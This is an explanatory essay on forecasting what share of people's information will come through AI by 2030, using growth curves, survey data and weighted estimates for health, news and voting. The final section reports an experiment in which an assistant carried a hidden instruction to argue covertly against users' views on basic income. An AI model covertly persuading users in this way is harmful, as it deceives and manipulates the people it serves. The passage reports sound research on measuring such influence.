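People of every age are taking up AI, and younger generations replacing older ones will add little to its use before 2030, so a forecaster can fit one curve to the whole adult population. Use of a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while few people know about it, then quickly, then slowly again once most people who want it have it. Three surveys are enough to draw such a curve, but they barely constrain its ceiling, the level at which it flattens out.

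### Two growth curves

The simplest S-shape is the logistic curve, which *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* describes as one of the most widely used models of population growth. Applied to AI, it is:

**growth in *y* per year = *r* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*K*)**

Here *y* is the share of people who use AI, *K* is the ceiling, and *r* is the growth rate while use is still rare. The term in brackets is the part of the ceiling that is still unfilled. If the ceiling is 80% and 8% of people use AI, use grows at nine tenths of *r*. At 72%, it grows at only a tenth of *r*. The rise in percentage points is largest at half the ceiling. Starting from a level *y*₀, the level after *t* years is:

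***y*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + ((*K* − *y*₀)/*y*₀) × e^(−*rt*))**

The logistic curve treats adoption as contagious, so if nobody used a product, nobody would ever start. In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that adds influence from outside:

**growth in *y* per year = (*p* + *q* × *y*/*K*) × (*K* − *y*)**

*K* − *y* is the share of people who will eventually use the product but haven't started. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the fraction of them who start each year because of outside influence, such as advertising or a new button on their phone. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how much more likely they are to start as more people use the product. If *p* is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve with *r* equal to *q*.

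Bass developed his model for durable goods such as refrigerators, which households keep for years. But a person can use an assistant one week and not the next, so the ceiling for weekly use is the level at which as many people stop as start.

### What three surveys can't show

In the Reuters Institute's six-country surveys, the share of people who used AI to get information in the past week was 11% in 2024, 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. Three equally spaced points on a logistic curve determine its ceiling:

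***K* = [*y*₁²(*y*₀ + *y*₂) − 2*y*₀*y*₁*y*₂] / (*y*₁² − *y*₀*y*₂)**

The formula works because the gap between 1/*y* and 1/*K* shrinks by the same factor over periods of equal length. That means (1/*y*₁ − 1/*K*)² = (1/*y*₀ − 1/*K*) × (1/*y*₂ − 1/*K*), and solving for *K* gives the formula. With the survey figures, *K* is (576 × 49 − 20,064) / (576 − 418) = 8,160/158, or about 52%.

A logistic curve is symmetrical around its halfway point, so if the two rises are equal, the formula puts the ceiling at exactly twice the middle figure. Here the rises were 13 and 14 points, so the ceiling is a little more than twice 24%. A forecast that AI use will soon level off at about half the population would therefore depend on a one-point difference between the two rises. Moving the last two figures by two points each, within the margin that the Reuters Institute disregards, changes the result completely.

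| 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 24% | 38% | 52% |
| 11% | 26% | 36% | 40% |
| 11% | 22% | 40% | 121% |

A ceiling of 121% is impossible, and figures of 11%, 22% and 44% would give no ceiling, because use would double each time. The published figures are rounded to whole numbers, and the unrounded ones could put the ceiling anywhere from about 46% to 62%. For news, the figures of 3%, 6% and 9% give a ceiling of 12%, but use among people aged 18 to 24 is already higher than that.

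As past population forecasts illustrate, a logistic curve's good fit to past data does not show that its ceiling is right. The biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted logistic curves to the human population and predicted a series of ceilings. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* reports that the population passed each of them without pause. Pearl and Lowell Reed's curve for the United States matched the population up to 1930, but *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* notes that growth in later decades was much greater.

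We have to choose the ceiling by argument instead. Suppose it is 80%. In 2025, 24% of people used AI for information and another 56% could still start, a ratio of 0.43. In 2026, 38% used it and 42% could still start, a ratio of 0.90, which is 2.11 times as high. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows by the same factor every year. At 2.11 a year, it would reach about 18 to 1 in 2030, so 18/19 of the 80%, or about 76% of people, would use AI for information.

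The Bass model gives almost the same answer. With a ceiling of 80%, fitting rises of 13 and 14 points gives a *p* of about 0.14 and a *q* of about 0.38, and the model reaches 75% in 2030. The choice of curve therefore matters much less than the choice of ceiling.

The last two surveys were actually just over 14 months apart, so the yearly growth factor is lower than 2.11. Correcting for this reduces the logistic forecast for autumn 2030 from 76% to 73%. The next table shows the corrected forecasts for several ceilings.

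| Assumed ceiling | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 54% | 59% |
| 70% | 49% | 58% | 66% |
| 80% | 50% | 61% | 73% |
| 90% | 51% | 63% | 79% |

The forecasts for 2027 are so close together that next year's survey will probably not help much in choosing between them. By 2028, a survey could distinguish a ceiling of 60% from one of 80%, but probably not 80% from 90%.

### Arguments about the ceiling

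The share of people who use AI for information is the share who use AI multiplied by the fraction of those users who get information from it. In 2026, that was 51% × 75%, or 38%. If 90% of people eventually used AI weekly and 90% of those users got information from it, the ceiling would be 81%. If those figures were 75% and 80%, it would be 60%. A forecaster can then consider what might raise or lower each figure.

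Convenience, the most common reason people give for using AI, is a strong reason to expect a high ceiling. Simon reports that 56% of respondents also chose being able to use ordinary language. Neither advantage is likely to disappear. But people also find it convenient to keep doing what they already do. Moran, Rosala and Brown (2025), of the user research firm Nielsen Norman Group, watched people carry out their own research tasks and found that many still went to Google by default. Their study was qualitative, so it can't show how many people do this.

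People who keep using Google will encounter AI there anyway. Eddy reports that the share of Americans who never come across AI summaries or don't use search engines fell from 13% to 8% in a year. Only 4% don't use search engines at all, so the maximum share exposed to summaries could be well over 90%. Each person could also see more summaries. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) put them at the top of only about 10% of US search results in January. The earlier estimate of AI's share of search questions assumed 50%, and using 10% instead would lower that estimate from 38% to 21%. Google has since introduced a new AI search that WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* describes as formulating an answer in place of direct links.

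Whether this raises the surveyed share depends on what respondents count as using AI. YouGov warns that some questions pick up only intentional use, while others also pick up AI replies that people happen to see in Google results. A ceiling is therefore meaningful only for a particular question. In its own survey, YouGov found weekly personal use of 37% in the US and 43% in the Netherlands, the highest of any country surveyed, but it advises readers to focus more on differences between countries than on the exact levels.

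Better models could bring back people who tried AI and lost interest. In 2025, about a quarter of the Reuters Institute's respondents had tried an assistant but did not use one weekly. Weekly use has since risen sharply, though the surveys don't show how much of the rise came from returning users. Many users also find assistants worth paying for. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of people have paid access to AI, the same share as have paid access to news. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that about two in three people across 21 countries had used AI in the past year. If that is right, many people who have never used AI would still have to start for weekly use to reach a ceiling of 80%.

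The strongest evidence for a lower ceiling is that roughly seven in ten American non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. If none of them started, use would level off at around 65%. Some may start anyway, because their friends and employers will probably use AI more, and because they won't always have to seek it out.

Distrust seems less likely to keep people away. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 53% of consumers distrusted AI summaries and 61% wanted to be able to turn them off. Yet exposure kept growing, and attitudes in several countries have improved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France. People also use answers they don't fully trust.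 In 2025, half of those who saw AI answers in search trusted them, and many told the Reuters Institute that they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere. Distrust may therefore reduce AI's influence on beliefs more than its reach.

Knowing more about AI could also reduce its use slightly. The Reuters Institute gave respondents true-or-false questions about AI and found that, among people equally aware of AI products, those who scored higher used AI slightly less, because they knew more about its limitations. If schools teach those limitations well, the ceiling might be a little lower, but the effect looks too small to matter much.

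Low interest in news limits AI's role in news, but not in other kinds of information. Even if everyone became as keen on news as the "news lovers" The Decoder describes, AI's reach for news would be only 18% given today's habits. An 80% ceiling for news would therefore require a much larger change in behaviour than an 80% ceiling for information in general.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user, could affect the forecast in two opposite ways. An agent asked to book a hotel might read fifty reviews and show the user none of them. The user would depend on AI more but have fewer information episodes. The effect must be small so far, because Simon reports that 67% of people had not used an agent in the past week and only 14% had used one for a real task. But in the Reuters Institute's survey of 280 media leaders, 75% expected agents to have a large or very large impact on the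 news industry.

Regulation could quickly lower exposure to summaries by requiring the off switch that many consumers want or by delaying a launch. In 2025, when France still lacked Google's summaries, people there were less than half as likely as people in the UK to recall seeing an AI answer in search. Regulators would find it harder to reduce the use of assistants, since people open those by choice.

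Many publishers have also tried to block the programs that collect text for AI companies, Columbia Journalism Review reports, which leaves fewer articles available to AI systems. A publisher that blocks ChatGPT loses few visitors, because Google search sends publishers about 500 times as many, according to the Reuters Institute. But others have chosen to sell access, including the Guardian and Axios to OpenAI and the New York Times to Amazon. Blocking is more likely to make answers worse than to drive users away. Columbia Journalism Review describes research by Marianne Aubin Le Quéré in which Google's summaries were shorter and less specific for places with little local news, and warns that readers may not realise what is missing.

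At a ceiling of 80%, AI would be about as common a source of information as search engines are now in Britain. That seems plausible if respondents count AI answers in search, but somewhat high if they count only assistants. Most of the ceilings these arguments support fall between 60% and 90%.

### How earlier forecasts did

Gartner (2024) predicted in February 2024 that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 because of chatbots and other virtual agents. The prediction includes no starting year or data source, and "traditional" is ambiguous. If it excludes any search that produces an AI summary, the prediction is much easier to fulfil.

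Gartner was probably wrong if "search volume" means the number of queries people type into search engines. OpenAI's figure of 20 search-like ChatGPT queries for every 100 Google searches allows a rough check. Even if all 20 would otherwise have gone to Google, Google would have lost only 20 of 120 queries, or 17%. If other assistants received another 10, the loss would be 30 of 130, or 23%. People must have asked assistants some questions they would never have typed into Google, so the true loss is probably smaller.

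Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, objected that Gartner had assumed search engines would stay the same. That was a good criticism, since Google added its own AI answers and gave people a reason to stay. But the publication also argued that AI was basically too expensive to replace search, because an AI chat cost about ten times as much as an ordinary query. That argument looks weak now that Google itself answers searches with AI.

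In the Reuters Institute's *Trends and Predictions 2025* (2025), 74% of 326 news leaders were worried that search traffic would decline. In the year to November 2025, publishers' traffic from Google search fell by a third. Publishers later forecast an average fall of 43% over three years, or about 17% a year, which is half the previous year's pace. At that earlier pace, traffic would fall by 70% over the three years. Individual forecasts varied widely, with a few publishers expecting to lose less than 20% and about a fifth expecting to lose more than 75%. Nobody can check the forecast until about the start of 2029.

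The score will depend heavily on the starting date and the measure. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) also reports that search traffic had fallen by only 21% since May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites, traffic must have risen by about 18% before it fell by a third. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that publishers lost half their Google search traffic in two years, but its evidence is that search fell from 51% to 27% of referrals. That could happen without any loss of search traffic. For example, if a site still received 51 visitors from search while its total rose from 100 to 189, search's share would fall from 51% to 27%.

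Simon predicted in late 2025 that the use of AI as an information gateway would "only rise further" in 2026, and later pointed out, correctly, that it had. The prediction was easy to get right, because a rise to 27% would have confirmed it as well as the actual rise to 38%. Simon also gave no probability, so the prediction has no Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who had given a 95% chance of a rise would have scored 0.0025, and one who had given 60% would have scored 0.16.

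A harder test of a forecast is whether it beats a simple rule. Someone who knew only the 2024 and 2025 figures could have extended a straight line and forecast 37% for 2026, one point below the actual figure. A logistic curve with an 80% ceiling would have given 43%, and repeating the previous year's percentage growth would have given 52%. But a straight line is riskier over four years than over one, because by autumn 2030 it reaches about 85%, which is above most of the plausible ceilings.

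Expert panels have mostly made predictions in words. Ahead of 2026, the Reuters Institute asked 17 experts how AI would change the news, and iMEdD Lab's *Reuters Institute* lists AI becoming "a primary gateway to news" as a main theme of their answers. That was premature, since 9% of people use AI for news each week, but the experts were right to expect that people would turn to chatbots more for information. A panel would be more useful if each member gave a probability for a precise question, such as the earlier one about the 2030 survey. Forecasters could also put that question on a public platform such as Metaculus, where others could challenge their estimates and everyone's record would be visible.

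### Combining models into a range

An 80% range is one that the forecaster expects to contain the result eight times out of ten. To build one, the forecaster weights each model by how likely that model is to be roughly right. The weights in this example are only illustrative, and they include one for the possibility that growth will stall, as the internet's growth as a news source did in the mid-2000s.

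| Model | Weight | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Use stalls near its present level | 10% | 40% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 60% | 25% | 59% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 80% | 45% | 73% |
| Logistic, ceiling of 90% | 20% | 79% |

The weighted average is 67%. A range around it has to allow for both the differences between the models and the error in each model's forecast for its own scenario, say typically six points, slightly more than the 80% curve's miss for 2026. A computer can pick a model at random according to the weights, add a random error of that typical size to its forecast, and repeat this 10,000 times. Removing the lowest and highest tenths of the results leaves a range of about 48% to 82%, with a median of 70%.

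Averaging the ends of each model's 80% range would give about 60% to 75%, which is far too narrow because it ignores how much the models' forecasts differ. The three logistic models all predict that use will keep growing, but they use the same survey data, so this counts as one piece of evidence rather than three.

The range should be only as wide as the uncertainty requires. The interval score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Again, lower is better. For the 2026 result of 38%, a range of 35% to 40% would have scored 5. A range of 20% to 60%, which is almost too wide to be useful, would have scored 40. A range of 40% to 45% would have scored 25, with 5 for its width and 20 for missing the result by two points.

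Faster AI progress could raise the growth rate, the ceiling or both. With the ceiling at 80%, a 50% higher growth rate would raise the 2030 forecast only from 73% to 78%, because few potential users would remain. If the ceiling also rose to 90%, the forecast would be 86%. Halving the growth rate with the ceiling at 80% would lower the forecast to 61%. Slower progress could therefore lower the forecast by more than faster progress could raise it, unless faster progress also leads people who now have no interest in AI to start using it.

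But use does not closely track progress. Models improved throughout the period from 2024 to 2026, yet weekly use in the US rose by only five points between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, then by 13 points between 2025 and 2026. A forecaster who expects rapid progress should therefore adjust the weights moderately. Changing them from 10%, 25%, 45% and 20% to 5%, 15%, 45% and 35% would raise the average from 67% to 71%. A forecaster who expects progress to slow might choose 20%, 35%, 35% and 10%, which would lower the average to 62%.

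## A worked forecast for 2030

This forecast covers adults in rich democracies in autumn 2030. It counts an information episode as going through AI if the person got the information from an AI assistant or an AI summary, but it excludes articles that journalists drafted with AI. If all adults are treated as one group, the share of episodes that go through AI is reach multiplied by the fraction of users' episodes that go through AI. Reach is the share of adults who use AI for a topic within a set period. That period is a week for everyday facts and news, and the last weeks of a campaign for voting. For health and purchases it is a month, since many people go a week without a medical question.

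Some of the present-day figures come from surveys, and the rest are assumptions. All the values for 2030 are judgements made for this forecast. The data on health and voting are all American, but this is probably a small problem because Americans are close to average in their use of AI. Simon reports that 35% of them used it to get information in the past week, compared with 38% across six countries.

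### Everyday facts and advice

The 38% includes people who used AI to research a topic (24%), to get advice (20%) or to answer factual questions (18%). Others only saw AI summaries, which 57% of people saw in search results. Together, assistants and summaries would reach 57% of people if everyone who used an assistant also saw a summary, and 95% if nobody did both. If the two habits were unrelated, the figure would be 1 − (0.62 × 0.43), or 73%. People who ask assistants a lot of questions probably also search a lot, so 65% is a reasonable assumption.

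Pew Research Center reports that 42% of all American adults search for information with chatbots. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) instead describes the 42% as a share of chatbot users, which would be only about 21% of adults.

AI writes roughly 38% of the answers people get when they look something up, according to the earlier estimate for search questions. Suppose look-ups make up 40% of everyday episodes, and the rest come from sources such as friends and television. AI's share of all episodes is then 0.38 × 0.4, or 15%. Among the people AI reaches, the share is 23%. If Google shows summaries for only a tenth of searches, AI's share of all episodes is nearer 8%.

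### Health

Health has the best data, because one survey asked about AI and other sources together. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 5,111 adults surveyed in October 2025 said they got health information from each of seven sources. The next table converts their answers into episodes by assuming that "often" means four, "sometimes" two and "rarely" one.

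| Source | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Episodes per 100 people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 51% | 35% | 10% | 284 | 25% |
| People with a similar health issue | 18% | 48% | 21% | 189 | 17% |
| Major health websites | 23% | 37% | 21% | 187 | 16% |
| News organisations | 11% | 35% | 29% | 143 | 13% |
| Government health agencies | 10% | 35% | 31% | 141 | 12% |
| Social media | 11% | 24% | 25% | 117 | 10% |
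| AI chatbots | 7% | 15% | 18% | 76 | 7% |

Counting the answers as ten, three and one instead would put chatbots at 6%, so the result doesn't depend much on the values. But it leaves out AI summaries. If people were reading an AI summary in a quarter of the episodes they attributed to health websites, AI's share would be 11%.

Estimates of how many people use AI for health vary widely. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of adults ever do so for at least one of eight reasons. KFF, a health policy research organisation, ran two polls within a few months of each other. In one, 32% said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year (KFF, 2026). In the other, in May, 59% said they used it at least "occasionally", apparently because people who hardly ever use it also chose that answer.

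Monthly use is a firmer measure. KFF found that it rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. Adding people who only read summaries might bring reach to 45%. Under that assumption, an 11% share of all episodes would be about 24% of episodes among the people reached.

AI sometimes adds to people's other sources of health information rather than replacing them. Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, so some appointments may never happen. But between 20% and 25% use chatbots for help with lab results, treatments or a doctor's diagnosis. These people have usually seen the doctor already, so the chatbot conversation counts as an episode in addition to the doctor's. Conversations with doctors and fellow patients make up about 42% of health episodes in the table, and AI probably won't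 replace most of them by 2030.

### Purchases

The figures for purchases are all assumptions, not based on any shopping survey. They count only occasions when someone is trying to choose a product or service, because advertisements that people see by chance would otherwise outnumber everything else.

In a typical week, 20% of people ask AI for advice, and only some of that advice is about what to buy. More people will see an AI summary when they search for the best washing machine. A monthly reach of 35% seems plausible. AI might supply 12% of those buyers' episodes, since they also read customer reviews, visit shops and ask friends. Multiplying the two gives a share of about 4%.

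### News

AI is still a small source of news, though more people have tried it. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 2% of adults got news from AI chatbots often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. A year later, the share who never did was about 65%. The growth may be recent, since the Reuters Institute found no growth in the US between early 2025 and early 2026.

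Few people turn first to a chatbot when news breaks. PRSA's *Breaking News Paths* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 1% of Americans said they did, compared with 36% who turned first to their preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. People more often use AI afterwards. The Reuters Institute found that asking a follow-up question was the most common use among people who get news from chatbots (42%), ahead of getting the latest news (35%).

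In Simon's survey, 9% of people used AI for news in the past week and 20% saw a news summary that AI had written as bullet points. Allowing for some overlap, and for people who read AI summaries about the background to a story, AI reaches perhaps 30% of people. If it supplies 8% of these people's news episodes, its share of all news episodes is 2.4%. Both the 30% and the 8% are assumptions.

### Voting

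*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) describes a survey of 5,273 adults, conducted about two weeks before the 2026 midterm elections. Eleven percent of adults under 50 used chatbots this way, compared with 4% of those 50 and older. Among these users, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere. Four in ten, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate.

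More people expected to use AI than did. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll by Change Research in which 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots, while 68% were likely to use news articles. The two polls covered different populations, and some people will have asked a chatbot in the final two weeks. Still, a forecaster should probably discount voters' stated plans.

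Many people are also reluctant to use AI to decide how to vote. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to support, and 56% never used chatbots to learn about politics.

Change Research expected far more voters to encounter AI in search results than in chatbots. If we assume that search summaries bring AI's reach to 25% of voters and that AI supplies 8% of those voters' election episodes, then AI's share of all voters' election episodes is 2%.

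### Low, central and high estimates

The low estimates assume that reach stays where it is and that people who use AI rely on it slightly less, perhaps because regulators require an off switch for summaries. The high estimates assume that nearly everyone uses AI for everyday questions and that it becomes a normal source of news.

| Subject | Now | Low, 2030 | Central, 2030 | High, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
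| Everyday facts and advice | 65% × 23% = 15% | 65% × 20% = 13% | 85% × 35% = 29.75% | 95% × 50% = 47.5% |
| Health | 45% × 24% = 11% | 45% × 20% = 9% | 70% × 30% = 21% | 85% × 45% = 38.25% |
| Purchases | 35% × 12% = 4% | 35% × 10% = 3.5% | 65% × 20% = 13% | 85% × 40% = 34% |
| News | 30% × 8% = 2.4% | 30% × 6% = 1.8% | 45% × 15% = 6.75% | 70% × 30% = 21% |
| Voting | 25% × 8% = 2% | 25% × 6% = 1.5% | 45% × 12% = 5.4% | 70% × 25% = 17.5% |

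In each cell, the first number is reach, the second is the fraction of users' episodes that go through AI, and the third is the episode share.

For everyday facts, the growth curves gave a median of 70% for assistants alone, and summaries should raise that to about 85%. If look-ups are still 40% of episodes, a share of 29.75% would mean AI writes about three quarters of the answers people look up. The high estimate is above 40%, so it would also require people to ask AI things they now ask a friend or don't ask at all.

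Monthly use of chatbots for health has been growing by about six percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach about 57% by autumn 2030, and AI summaries could plausibly bring the total to 70%. The central estimates for news and voting assume that much of the growth in reach comes from summaries, whose readers still get most of their information elsewhere. These estimates could easily be too low if people start routinely asking assistants for the day's news.

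### Two sets of weights

The total depends on how much weight each subject gets, and both sets of weights used here are assumptions. The first is based on how often people take in information on each subject, averaged over the year, so voting gets very little weight. The second is based on importance to public life and gives most of the weight to health, news and voting, where mistakes can lead to deaths or change who governs.

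| Subject | Central share | Weight by episodes | Contribution | Weight by importance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts and advice | 29.75% | 50% | 14.88 | 10% | 2.98 |
| Health | 21% | 8% | 1.68 | 25% | 5.25 |
| Purchases | 13% | 15% | 1.95 | 5% | 0.65 |
| News | 6.75% | 25% | 1.69 | 30% | 2.03 |
| Voting | 5.4% | 2% | 0.11 | 30% | 1.62 |
| Total | | 100% | 20.3% | 100% | 12.5% |

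AI's share of all episodes would therefore be about 20% in 2030, or about 13% when episodes are weighted by public importance. With the same weights, today's shares are about 10% and 6%, so both would roughly double. The weighted share is lower because people use AI most for the questions that matter least to other people.

The episode weights are uncertain because nobody has counted how many times a week an average adult learns something. If news made up half of all episodes and everyday facts a quarter, the first total would fall from 20% to 15%.

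### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Low to high | Total by episodes | Total by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts: fraction | 20% to 50% | 13.9% to 26.7% | 11.2% to 13.8% |
| Everyday facts: reach | 65% to 95% | 16.8% to 22.1% | 11.8% to 12.9% |
| Purchases: fraction | 10% to 40% | 19.3% to 22.3% | 12.2% to 13.2% |
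| News: fraction | 6% to 30% | 19.3% to 22.0% | 11.3% to 14.5% |
| Health: fraction | 20% to 45% | 19.7% to 21.1% | 10.8% to 15.1% |
| Health: reach | 45% to 85% | 19.7% to 20.7% | 10.6% to 13.6% |
| Voting: fraction | 6% to 25% | 20.2% to 20.4% | 11.7% to 14.3% |

The first total depends far more on the fraction of everyday episodes that go through AI than on any other input. The second depends most on the same fraction for health episodes. Surveys mostly measure reach, so the public data are weakest on these fractions. The recall question suggested earlier, about where people last learned something about their health, would improve the forecast more than another poll about how many people use ChatGPT.

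Multiplying two low values, and then assuming that every subject is low at once, gives a total of 8%. Doing the same with the high values gives 38%. Both outcomes are too unlikely to serve as the ends of an 80% range. Suppose instead that each input's low and high values mark its own 80% range, and that all five subjects rise or fall together. Setting every reach low or high moves the first total to 14.7% or 24.0%, and setting every fraction low or high moves it to 11.3% or 31.3%. If errors in reach are unrelated to errors in the fractions, their effects combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

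**Below: √(5.6² + 9.0²) = 10.6 points. Above: √(3.7² + 11.0²) = 11.6 points.**

The 80% range is therefore about 10% to 32% of all episodes. The same method gives about 6% to 22% with the weights for public importance.

### China and South Korea

AI's reach can grow quickly, as it has in China. According to Xinhua, the first approved Chinese chatbots opened to the public on August 31, 2023, and by the first half of 2026 more than half the population used generative AI. The six countries in the Reuters Institute's survey took almost four years from ChatGPT's release to reach 51%, though that figure is for weekly use and the Chinese figure has no stated period.

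Faster adoption alone would raise the total only from 20% to 24%, if a country reached the high value for reach in every subject while its users relied on AI only as much as in the central estimate. Adding more users couldn't raise the total much further, because most people would already be using AI for at least some everyday questions.

South Korea is itself a rich democracy and is probably a better guide to how the news estimate could go wrong. Press Gazette reports that weekly use of chatbots for news there has doubled or nearly doubled in a year, to 14%. South Koreans are used to getting news from aggregators such as Naver, and the Reuters Institute found that they most often use chatbots to get the news. In the UK and Canada, people most often ask for summaries. Getting headlines from a chatbot can replace using a news app, but having it summarize an article may only supplement the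 app. If 60% of South Koreans got AI-written news in 2030 and it made up a fifth of their news episodes, AI's share of news would be 12%, almost double the central estimate. That would raise South Korea's total by 1.3 points with the episode weights and 1.6 points with the importance weights.

South Korea, Thailand and Japan had some of the world's fastest growth in AI use between early 2025 and early 2026. Xinhua attributes this partly to models getting better at Asian languages. English speakers had good models from the start, so the US and the UK are unlikely to get a similar boost.

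### Readings that should change the forecast

By the end of 2028, repeats of five survey questions should show whether the central estimates are too high or too low. The next table gives a revised estimate for each subject and the percentage-point change in each total. The thresholds are judgements, set far enough from the expected values that sampling error alone is unlikely to push a result across them.

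| Question (latest figure) | Reading by 2028 | Revised share for 2030 | Change by episodes | Change by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for information in the past week, six countries (38%) | Above 65% | Everyday facts: 92% × 35% = 32.2% | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| | Below 45% | Everyday facts: 72% × 35% = 25.2% | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| See AI summaries often or extremely often, US (59%) | Above 75% | Everyday facts: 85% × 42% = 35.7% | +3.0 | +0.6 |
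| | Below 50% | Everyday facts: 85% × 28% = 23.8% | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| Use AI for health at least monthly, US (29%) | Above 50% | Health: 80% × 35% = 28% | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| | Below 33% | Health: 55% × 25% = 13.75% | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Call AI their main source of news, Digital News Report (1%) | 4% or more | News: 50% × 22% = 11% | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| | Still 1% | News: 45% × 10% = 4.5% | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Use chatbots for election information, US (8%) | 20% or more | Voting: 60% × 18% = 10.8% | +0.1 | +1.6 |
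| | 10% or less | Voting: 30% × 10% = 3% | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The first total would rise from 20% to about 26% if all five readings were high, and fall to about 14% if all five were low. Presidential campaigns attract more interest than midterms, so the election figure could rise from 8% to 12% in October 2028 even if voters were no more willing to consult AI. The November 2030 midterms will allow a fairer comparison with 2026.

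A good shopping survey could change the forecast, because it would replace an assumption. If it showed that people already get a fifth of their information about purchases from AI, the 2030 estimate for purchases should rise from 13% to perhaps 25%. That would add 1.8 points to the first total and 0.6 to the second.

A rise in ChatGPT messages would be weak evidence by itself that more of what people believe reaches them through AI, because few messages that involve media or ask ChatGPT to carry out a task are information episodes. OpenAI reports that making, analysing and finding images and other media is now the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages, and that people at work are more than twice as likely as people outside work to have ChatGPT carry out a task.

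## From exposure to changed beliefs

If AI writes about a fifth of what people read and hear in 2030, it won't necessarily cause a fifth of their changes of mind. To get from exposure to influence, a forecaster can estimate how far an AI system moves opinion on one question:

**change in opinion = people reached × chance the subject comes up × effect when it does × what lasts**

The first term is the share of the population that uses the system, and the second is the fraction of those users who discuss the subject with it. The third term, the effect, is the average change in their opinion compared with what they would otherwise have thought. The last term is the fraction of the effect that remains on the day that matters, such as election day. Suppose half of all voters use an assistant, a tenth of those users discuss a ballot measure with it, the conversation raises their support by ten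 percentage points, and half of that increase remains when they vote. Overall support rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 percentage points.

The formula gives a net change. If an assistant persuades five people to vote yes and five others to vote no, the net change is zero, but the influence share counts all ten. The formula therefore works best for a system that pushes everyone the same way, and it needs one more step to measure influence without a slant.

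### Points and standard deviations

Researchers report the size of an effect in two main units. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so support that rises from 40% to 41% has gained one point. Other researchers ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and call each step on that scale a point. An average gain of ten points on that scale could mean that everyone moved up by ten, or that a tenth of people moved from 0 to 100, so it does not necessarily mean that ten more people in every hundred would vote yes.

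The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers are spread, so shifts expressed in SDs can be compared across questions with different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one SD of the average. A shift of 0.36 SD would then move someone from the middle of the population to above 64% of it, and a shift of 0.034 SD would move them above 51%.

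### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a particular subject, so it is certain to come up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested what happens when people talk about whatever they like. The researchers built their own AI assistant, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another assistant could transfer their preferences. Everyone spent about four weeks getting used to an ordinary version.

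The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks, ending in late September 2026. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, which is regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It could do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only if the user was already discussing a related topic such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

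Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations. An AI company might also have a motive to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a vote. The covert arguments moved that vote by 1 point, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The interval for the covert arguments runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so they may have had no effect on the vote or may have moved it by more than three points.

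One reason for the small effect was that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the assistant mention it. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. The researchers also paid these people for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

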